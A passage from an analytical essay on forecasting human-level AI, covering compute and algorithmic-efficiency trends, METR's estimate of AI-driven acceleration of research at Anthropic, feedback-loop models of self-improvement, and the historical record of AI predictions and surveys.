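If spending on chips keeps growing at its recent pace, even a breakthrough that cut the computing power needed a hundredfold would bring the date forward by less than three years. It would bring the date forward by ten years if computing power grew only as fast as chips got cheaper and methods didn't otherwise improve. A forecaster who expects spending on chips to level off therefore has more reason to consider possible breakthroughs in algorithms than one who expects the boom to continue.

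Nobody could keep up fivefold growth for as long as the first three rows require, so the formula is more useful for smaller gaps. Cotra's short-horizon network needs about 10³¹ FLOP, 4.3 powers of ten above the largest run. Closing that gap with chips alone would take about six years and, at the spending assumed earlier, some $500 billion for one training run. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, it would take under four years and the run would cost about $34 billion, which a few companies could raise.

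The base year also matters. Cotra stated her computing requirements for 2020 methods. If methods improved threefold a year after that, they had already cut those requirements by a factor of about 240, or 2.4 powers of ten, by 2025. Leaving out those five years of progress would add about two years to the wait in the last example.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers have to infer *A* by comparing how much computation different methods need for the same result, because they can't look it up as they can the price of a chip.

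In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how fast algorithms improved, using the text-prediction errors of models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, which means efficiency grew nearly threefold a year. Their 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to efficiency growing between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year. These figures describe the years before companies relied heavily on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

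Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, got a similar number from METR's time horizons. They assumed the horizon doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. From models trained with identical methods but different amounts of compute, they estimated that ten times the compute makes the horizon only about 2.8 times as long. At that rate, 3.3-fold growth requires about 14 times as much effective compute each year. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, so better methods account for the remaining factor of about 3.5.

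This estimate concerns useful tasks and includes the gains from training that comes after the model has learned to predict text. It is also very imprecise. Whitfill and colleagues give a 95% interval of about twofold to 37-fold a year, because any error in how much computation lengthens the horizon changes the remainder credited to algorithms. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the yearly gain at about sixfold, with a range from 1 (no gain) to 50. The gap of 14.3 powers of ten would take 20 years to close at the low end of that range and 6 years at the high end.

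A method's advantage can depend on the size of the training run. Suppose a new design halves the computation needed for a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need 1/128 as much computation as the old design. Researchers who test it only on small models would therefore see a much smaller improvement than those who test it on the largest ones.

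Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the past gain from better algorithms depended on scale. The individual improvements they tested at small scale, combined with those others had measured, explained less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, out of an estimated total of 22,000-fold. Most of the rest that they could explain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage grows with scale.

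This makes it harder for the forecaster to separate chips from methods. If part of the growth in *A* appears only because *C* is growing, a company that stops buying chips will also benefit less from the methods it already has. The average of threefold a year also obscures a few large jumps, and nobody knows when the next will come. Threefold is still a reasonable figure for the past decade, but the trend is less dependable than the fall in chip prices, which comes from thousands of separate improvements.

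### Whether new ideas need more chips

Researchers usually find out whether a method works by trying it. If this requires large experiments, a shortage of chips slows the search for better methods as well as the training of models.

Whitfill and colleagues built this into their forecast. They borrowed a standard model from economics, in which ideas become harder to find as a field advances. If *X* is the computation available for experiments, the yearly growth rate of *A* is proportional to

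X^λ ÷ A^β.

The number λ describes how much additional experiments help, and β describes how much harder each further improvement becomes. If computation for experiments (*X*) grows quickly, efficiency (*A*) improves faster, but the higher *A* gets, the harder it is to improve, so progress slows again. Eventually *A* grows at λ/β times the rate of *X*. So when growth in computing power halves, growth in efficiency also halves, and the time horizon grows half as fast.

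They checked one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods were nearly the same and only the computation varied. On a logarithmic chart, horizons lengthened with computation along roughly straight lines of similar slope, over about four powers of ten. The lines bent downward slightly at the top, and two families are a small sample, so they call the evidence consistent with the model but not decisive.

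They based the forecast on OpenAI's spending plans, in which computing power grows at about the usual rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. One that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it would have under that trend. The more reliable model is delayed longer because more progress is still needed when growth slows. If the slight bend in their lines is real, the delays are even longer, and a model that completes week-long tasks half the time arrives seven years late instead of two.

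Since then, AI models have improved faster than the earlier trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months. Between GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview, it doubled more than twice in well under a year, whereas the trend gives fewer than two doublings in a full year. This doesn't refute the forecasting model, which concerns what happens after growth in computing power slows, because that slowdown hasn't happened yet.

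The forecast's weakest assumption is that only experiments matter. Whitfill and colleagues leave out researchers' work, partly to keep the mathematics simple, and acknowledge that this is contestable. They also tried a version that includes researchers, using an earlier estimate for OpenAI in which labour counts for about two-thirds of the research input and experiments for one-third. In that version, halving the growth of computing power slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because the researchers are human, and hiring limits how fast their numbers can grow. If AI systems can do the researchers' work, the supply of labour could grow much faster, and the forecast no longer applies.

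### How much AI speeds up AI research

For years the main evidence on whether AI speeds up programmers was their own reports, which are unreliable. METR (2025) ran a randomized trial in which experienced software developers did some tasks with early-2025 AI tools and some without. They felt faster with the tools, but those tasks took 19% longer. By February 2026, METR (2026) had data suggesting that newer models do speed developers up, although it no longer considered the trial method reliable.

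Later figures are higher and harder to interpret. In a survey from May 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In *When AI builds itself*, the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding tools alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis.

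Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up as one where the company would be equally happy to give up AI entirely if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The post describes a fourfold gain at Anthropic as very unlikely by that standard.

In informal polls on the company's internal chat, staff using its best unreleased model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice what they had said about an earlier model a few months before. Even if they are right, research as a whole would speed up by much less. Suppose that half the time in a project goes on waiting for experiments to run, and that AI makes the other half 12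 times as fast. The project then takes

0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.54

of its former time, which is a speed-up of only about 1.85.

METR avoided this problem by looking at the models Anthropic produced. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the findings of a small team that investigated research at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, measures of how efficient its methods had become, and its own analyses. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. thezvi quotes the main results at length.

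Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Its models' scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks the uncertainty is wider than this interval suggests and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This matters for the argument from computing power because it means something other than buying chips faster had raised the pace. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If this means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

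*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with the Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it also covers newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

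All these numbers concern what METR calls well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that a computer or an answer key can check, so they may overstate progress on ordinary work. According to Infobae, METR also considers it possible that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any return to a normal pace look like acceleration. But the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research and speeds it up further.

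Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published test scores support some kind of acceleration, but the claim that AI caused most of it depends largely on METR's judgement of material that outsiders can't see.

If progress continued at 1.9 times the old pace, a ten-year wait would shrink to a little over five years. At 1.3 times it would be almost eight years, and at 3 times just over three. Any of these would change a forecast seriously. Even the cautious figure of 1.3 brings the date forward by more than a hundredfold breakthrough would if computing power kept growing at its recent rate. However, this calculation applies only to abilities that progress at the same rate as the index, and an ability that needs a new invention may not.

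### Other explanations for the acceleration

After the report appeared, nostalgebraist, the blogger who criticized Cotra's model, proposed a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread with comments from later years. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when public data show a speedup of about the same size. On this account, each company sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice to four times the original trend. Perhaps Anthropic simply began large-scale training in reasoning later than OpenAI did.

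Epoch AI's analysis independently supports part of this. It compared several ways of describing progress and found that, on three of four measures, two separate straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on a test of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. A change in training methods can therefore double the pace of progress without help from automated AI researchers.

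The drop to 1.4 when other companies' models are included also fits this explanation. But METR had seen internal records of how Anthropic trained its models and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, while allowing for other causes in late 2025. Both explanations may be partly right, with new training methods starting the acceleration and AI assistance contributing more of it over time.

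*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) fits several alternative curves to the data in METR's chart. A one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matches the points quite well. On this reading, much of the apparent acceleration came from a single move to a larger class of model, which the company can't repeat every few months, and the rest is a real increase in pace. However, the chart has so few models that several curves fit about equally well.

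More data should help separate these explanations. If a change in training methods caused the acceleration, Anthropic's progress should continue at a steady, higher rate. If a jump to larger models caused it, the rate should fall back somewhat toward the old one. If AI is speeding up its own development, the rate should keep climbing as each new model becomes a better assistant than the last. By nostalgebraist's reading, the line since late 2025 is roughly straight so far, which is mild evidence against a strong feedback loop, though a loop that was only beginning would look much the same.

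METR's finding did not surprise some people who follow the subject closely, but others changed their minds. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration then under way. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

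### Whether the loop can run away

Recursive self-improvement is the main reason given for expecting human-level AI, or something beyond it, within two or three years. Better AI does more of the research, the research produces better AI, and each round takes less time. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* raises the possibility that automated research could compress many years of progress into months, as it does in some economic models.

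Whether this would happen depends on a race between more researchers and harder problems. The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model with labour in it shows how the race works. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to

(X^0.33 × L^0.67)^λ ÷ A^β,

where *L* is the amount of research labour and λ/β is about 0.95. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run roughly twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. More labour speeds up progress, and the growing difficulty of the problems slows it down. Which of them wins depends on a single number:

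0.67 × 0.95 ≈ 0.64.

Because this number is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the feedback loop gradually weakens. If it were above 1, progress would keep accelerating even without new chips.

A feedback loop that weakens over time could still produce large gains. If automation suddenly gave a company a thousand times as much research labour as its human staff provided, then in this model its methods would improve almost 200,000-fold before progress slowed to its former pace. That is more than five powers of ten, enough to cover the gap to Cotra's short-horizon network without any extra chips. A large one-off burst might therefore bring the date forward by itself, so the usual question of whether there will be an explosion matters less for the date than it seems.

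But this result depends on the assumption that labour can always replace experiments. A thousand times as many researchers would share the same chips, so each could run only a thousandth as many tests. In the simpler model, where experiments are the only input, the extra researchers would contribute nothing. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, since better researchers waste fewer experiments but still need to run some. The finding by Gundlach and colleagues is evidence that the supply of chips limits progress tightly. If the most valuable improvements show their benefits only in large training runs, no AI, however clever, can discover them by running many small ones.

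METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found no sign that methods, data, or computing power for training or experiments would stop progress within the next 12 months. The team said it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and it had changed its mind about these limits several times as it learned more. The finding also covers only a year, and limits that don't slow progress while a company is doubling its chips might slow it once the company can no longer do that.

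The evidence so far is about AI that assists people. Anthropic's employees told METR that most of the acceleration comes from such help, although there were some signs that AI would soon do more on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much. He also says that METR concluded AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

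Anthropic says that, by its own measure, its model Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated the company's data and projected that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

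The last part of such a curve is the hardest to extrapolate. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research would go ten times as fast, and improving the automated part could not speed it up any further. The remaining tenth would probably include choosing what to work on and judging whether an unclear result is worth pursuing. A forecaster who thinks AI will soon do these things well has a strong case for a date before 2030, but one who thinks they require an idea nobody has had yet can accept all of METR's measurements and still expect a much later date.

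## How forecasts of human-level AI have turned out

People have been giving dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed to judge the forecasts. The famous early ones were far too soon. Since about 2022, though, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve, at least on tests.

### The early predictions

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. His best-known forecast, often dated to 1965, was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early predictions for Open Philanthropy, dates the sentence to 1960 and points out that Simon went on to say people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as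 operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Simon therefore expected machines to be technically able to do all human work, though not to replace everyone, and in 1985 they still weren't close to having that ability.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, the deadline was 1997. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion in science around 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond human intelligence in 1994, give or take ten years.

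These men had far too little computing power, although most of them didn't see that as the problem. By Eder's estimate, even the computers of 1994 had only about a millionth of the brain's raw power. Some early researchers believed that chess contained the essence of intelligence, so that working out how to play it well would solve most of the rest. The computer that eventually beat the world champion could only play chess. Good believed the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought one with a human baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with Newton's only slightly more than that.

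Hans Moravec expected in 1988 that the exponential growth of computing would lead to machines with humanlike abilities by about 2010, according to an anonymous website, The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026). He was roughly right about the hardware. Computing power kept growing exponentially, and by Bostrom's lower estimate the fastest supercomputer had enough by 2005. But this growth had not produced such machines by 2010.

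The failures of the 1960s are therefore fairly weak evidence about forecasts made today, because computers now probably have enough power to run a human-level mind. Moravec's failure is more relevant, because anyone who projects growth in computing power and assumes that the abilities will follow could repeat it.

### How common the optimism was

Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered how wrong the first forecasts had been. AI became fashionable again in the early 1980s, but mostly because of expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow job such as configuring orders for computers. In most decades, researchers did not promise human-level AI, although many people believe they promised it in every one.

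Even at the peak of optimism, opinion was divided. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The first two groups were too early, since the 50 years ended in 2022. The largest group, which people seldom quote, has been right so far.

Some of the most quotable predictions are doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation made up. The same article gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon for months. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions nevertheless lists the quotation among Minsky's failures. John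 McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, told a reporter in 1977 that the work would take conceptual breakthroughs and between five and 500 years, a range too wide to be of much use.

Sceptics as well as optimists have made mistakes. In a talk on past predictions, Armstrong says the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference more or less expected to reach AGI in a few months of work. In 1965, Hubert Dreyfus claimed that AI had almost reached the limit of its potential. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time. Dreyfus had good reasons to doubt the methods of the 1960s, but he was wrong about how far the field could go.

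### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked at how forecasters do in general in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for its arrival. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to one year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster gave one.

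The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. The most common choice was 16 to 25 years after the prediction, made in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert and 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One explanation people had offered is that such a date makes the forecaster's work look important but can't be proved wrong until the forecaster's career is over.

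This clustering is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Suppose human-level AI depends on a discovery with a 3.4% chance of happening in any year. The chance of it happening within 20 years is

1 − 0.966²⁰ ≈ 50%,

so a sensible forecaster would say "about twenty years", and would say it again the next year if nothing had happened. What a sensible forecaster wouldn't do is keep the 3.4% fixed for decades, because each year without the discovery is some evidence that it is harder than that.

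Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, an idea known as the Maes-Garreau law. They could estimate how long the forecaster had left to live for 55 predictions. Of these, 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the idea. Because the test covers only dates near the expected death, a thirty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years doesn't count as support for the law, despite also expecting to live to see it.

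Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion, that experts did no better than anyone else, rested on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the data didn't record who was an expert. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column used for the comparison recorded how people arrived at their dates, and "expert authority" was one of the possible methods. Moravec, Good, Schmidhuber and two others therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the error, blamed a miscommunication about the coding, and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

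Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's actual occupation, and the groups no longer looked alike.

| Forecasters | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People who work on AGI may be more optimistic because they know more about it, or optimists may be more likely to choose that work. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations, and Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". Collections of forecasts like this one also aren't random samples. About 70% of the forecasts in one that Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer contacted in 2011 and 2012.

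### What the surveys measure

Surveys avoid this problem by asking many researchers the same question, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, which questioned 2,778 researchers. The respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave a 50% chance that all occupations would become fully automatable by 2116.

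The two answers are 69 years apart, and the rounds before and after show the same inconsistency.

| Survey round | Every task, 50% date | Every occupation, 50% date | Waits, in years | Ratio of the waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 38 and 142 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 24 and 93 | 3.9 |
| 2024, published in 2026 | 2042 | 2098 | 18 and 74 | 4.1 |

The 2024 round brought the date for tasks forward by five years and the date for occupations by 18. The gap between the two dates has shrunk from 104 years to 56 since 2022, but researchers' answers to the two wordings are no more consistent. Both waits have shortened in about the same proportion, and the wait for occupations is still around four times as long.

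In the first survey, in 2016, the date for tasks was 2061. It moved by only one year in the six years to 2022, then by 13 years in the next survey, just after ChatGPT had made language models famous. If the researchers had expected the improvement, their dates would have changed less when it arrived.

The American public was once much more optimistic than the researchers. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports an earlier poll in which Americans' combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026. Experts' answers at the time, combined in the same way, gave 2061. A 50% forecast can fail without being unreasonable, but the public's showed no sign of special insight. The public has since underestimated how fast AI was improving.

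### Forecasts that were too slow

According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares dates from an expert survey with what happened. The experts were too pessimistic about language. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2026, but it could do so in 2021. They also expected it to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert by 2026, which Asterisk dates to 2022. They were too optimistic about some other tasks. They expected machines to beat the best human players of Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021, and neither had happened when the article appeared.

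In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, scored more recent forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) covers about 18 months and concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company heads were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company heads said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

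Todd includes his own mistakes. As a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, he expected AI to solve 32% of the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panelists expected METR's 80% time horizon to be three hours at the end of 2026, but it reached three hours in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the annual rate was $100 billion by July.

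He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, which then continued. He also misinterpreted test scores. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a test on which AI scores almost nothing may be only a few doublings from being solved.

The institute's own data support Todd's general finding but not all of his numbers. He says AI solved 53% of LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025, whereas the institute's figure for GPT-5.2 was 33%. Perhaps the two figures cover different models or versions of the test. Both are well above the median expert's forecast for 2026.

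The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In 2023, AI researchers thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In December 2024 their median date was slightly later, about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. Mathematicians may need years to confirm that proof, but Todd also points to hundreds of lesser open problems that AI had solved by October. He had given such a breakthrough a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in a forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

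Forecasts made a little earlier were mostly close, so "almost everyone" is too strong if it includes them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers in a survey with the results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of machine-learning research and fairly close on two other tests, but they underestimated the result on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points.

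Todd is also generous to the company heads. By mid-August, the anonymous website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had settled five prominent predictions and counted only one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Its misses include predictions that AI would be writing 90% of code (Dario Amodei of Anthropic), that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman of OpenAI), and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year (Elon Musk). Five hand-picked claims are a tiny sample, and people can disagree about what counts as joining the workforce. But Musk's claim was about something like human-level AI, and nobody can know whether it was only slightly early until such AI exists.

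In August 2026, Altman said that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*. He was referring to economic disruption from AI, which he had expected soon after GPT-4. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.

### Test scores and real work

Marcus, by contrast, says in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026) that projections of imminent AGI have always been far off. Missed dates like Musk's support him, but most of the near-term forecasts he objects to haven't come due. Better evidence for his view comes from what AI does inside the companies that build it.

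In November, the writer Ramez Naam collected some of that evidence in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. On this work, the 80% time horizon is about nine minutes at Google. At OpenAI, it is about 16 minutes after he allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools.

Naam uses scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to work out what the tests would have predicted. Among the models METR had measured, the time horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. Extending this relationship to the newest models gives a horizon of roughly nine hours for OpenAI's model, 33 times the company's figure, and roughly six hours for Google's, 41 times its figure.

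Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and someone who already knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. That would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam attributes much of the gap to the tests themselves, since a task that a computer can mark has to be tidier than most real work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls the difference between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

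Todd and Naam can both be right. Todd compares forecasts of AI test scores and revenue with the actual results, and most of the forecasts were too low. Naam compares test scores with what AI can do at work, and the scores greatly overstate it. A forecaster could underestimate next year's score and still overestimate what a machine with that score will be able to do. The early researchers who thought chess was the essence of intelligence overestimated what a machine that played it well would be able to do.

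How much the gap between the tests and real work affects a forecast depends on whether it is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work double every four months, as they recently have on METR's tests, real work lags the tests by about 20 months. Going from 16 minutes to a full working month takes a little over nine doublings, which would take about three years at four months per doubling but more than nine years at one year per doubling.

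Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. But that is only four months of data from one company. Researchers also choose which work to give AI, so the success rate can stay low even as the systems improve if researchers give them harder tasks. Naam's figures are a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as a description of ordinary work, but only weak evidence that progress at work will stay slow.

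### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) concludes from case studies that experts are usually overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. The AI Futures Project uses a model, publishes its probabilities and grades its own forecasts, so it is a good case for seeing how much these practices help.

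The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 that describes month by month how AI might become superhuman. Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the writers said in an added note that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can fall later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of later years, so a forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other single year and still think AGI will probably come after it.

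For much of 2026 the group's main milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's two best-known forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, changed their median forecasts several times.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Automated Coder |
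| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Automated Coder |
| November 2026 | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by a new Anthropic model, and cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. They judged then that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. By August, their estimate was 70–90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). So the scenario ran slightly ahead of events, but its revenue figure was too low. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning around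 $65 billion.

The August forecasts were also very wide. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Less than three months later, METR published its estimate of how much research at Anthropic had accelerated, and the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Lifland went from expecting the Automated Coder in 2030 to expecting a more advanced system, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027.

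A result with a 4% chance should make people doubt the model that produced it. Suppose a reader had thought the model 75% likely to be about right, and that a rival explanation would have given the acceleration a 30% chance. The odds in favour of the model fall from 3 to 1 to

3 × 0.04 ÷ 0.30 = 0.4 to 1,

which is a probability of about 29%. The model fares better if METR's estimate is too high, and METR itself would not be surprised by a much smaller acceleration.

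In November, Lifland and colleagues kept the model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. Among the rest, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. This method is shaky because it relies on the few futures that were least likely under the model, and the group hasn't worked out why the model went wrong. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, which mostly point to the second half of 2027 or the middle of 2028. The agreement is limited support for these dates because much of the evidence comes from one company over a short period.

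The group deserves credit for publishing numbers that could prove wrong and for admitting it when they did. But its record shows that even a careful forecast can be unstable. One report can move the median by more than two years, so the next will probably move it again, possibly in the other direction.

### What a poor record supports

Past forecasts of AI contain large errors in both directions, with different causes, so they don't support the common argument that the failures of Simon and Minsky are a reason to expect human-level AI late. The early optimists had too little computing power and misjudged how hard the problem was. Recent forecasters underestimated how fast test scores would rise. These recent errors don't justify simply moving today's forecasts earlier, because they concern tests and revenue, and Naam's figures suggest that AI can score well on tests while performing modestly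 at work.

If forecasters are generally worse than they think, the right correction is to spread the probability more widely, which makes both early and late arrival more likely. For example, a forecaster might give a median wait of 15 years for human-level AI. On a fairly narrow lognormal curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm of the wait, the chance of arrival within five years is about 1.4%, and so is the chance of a wait longer than 45 years. Someone who distrusts the forecaster and doubles the standard deviation would put each chance at about 14%, ten times as high.

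It is even possible to make a forecast from the record of failure alone. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI for about 70 years, since the Dartmouth conference, without success. Laplace's rule of succession treats every yearly chance of success as equally likely before any trials, and then updates on the failures. After 70 failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is

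m ÷ (71 + m).

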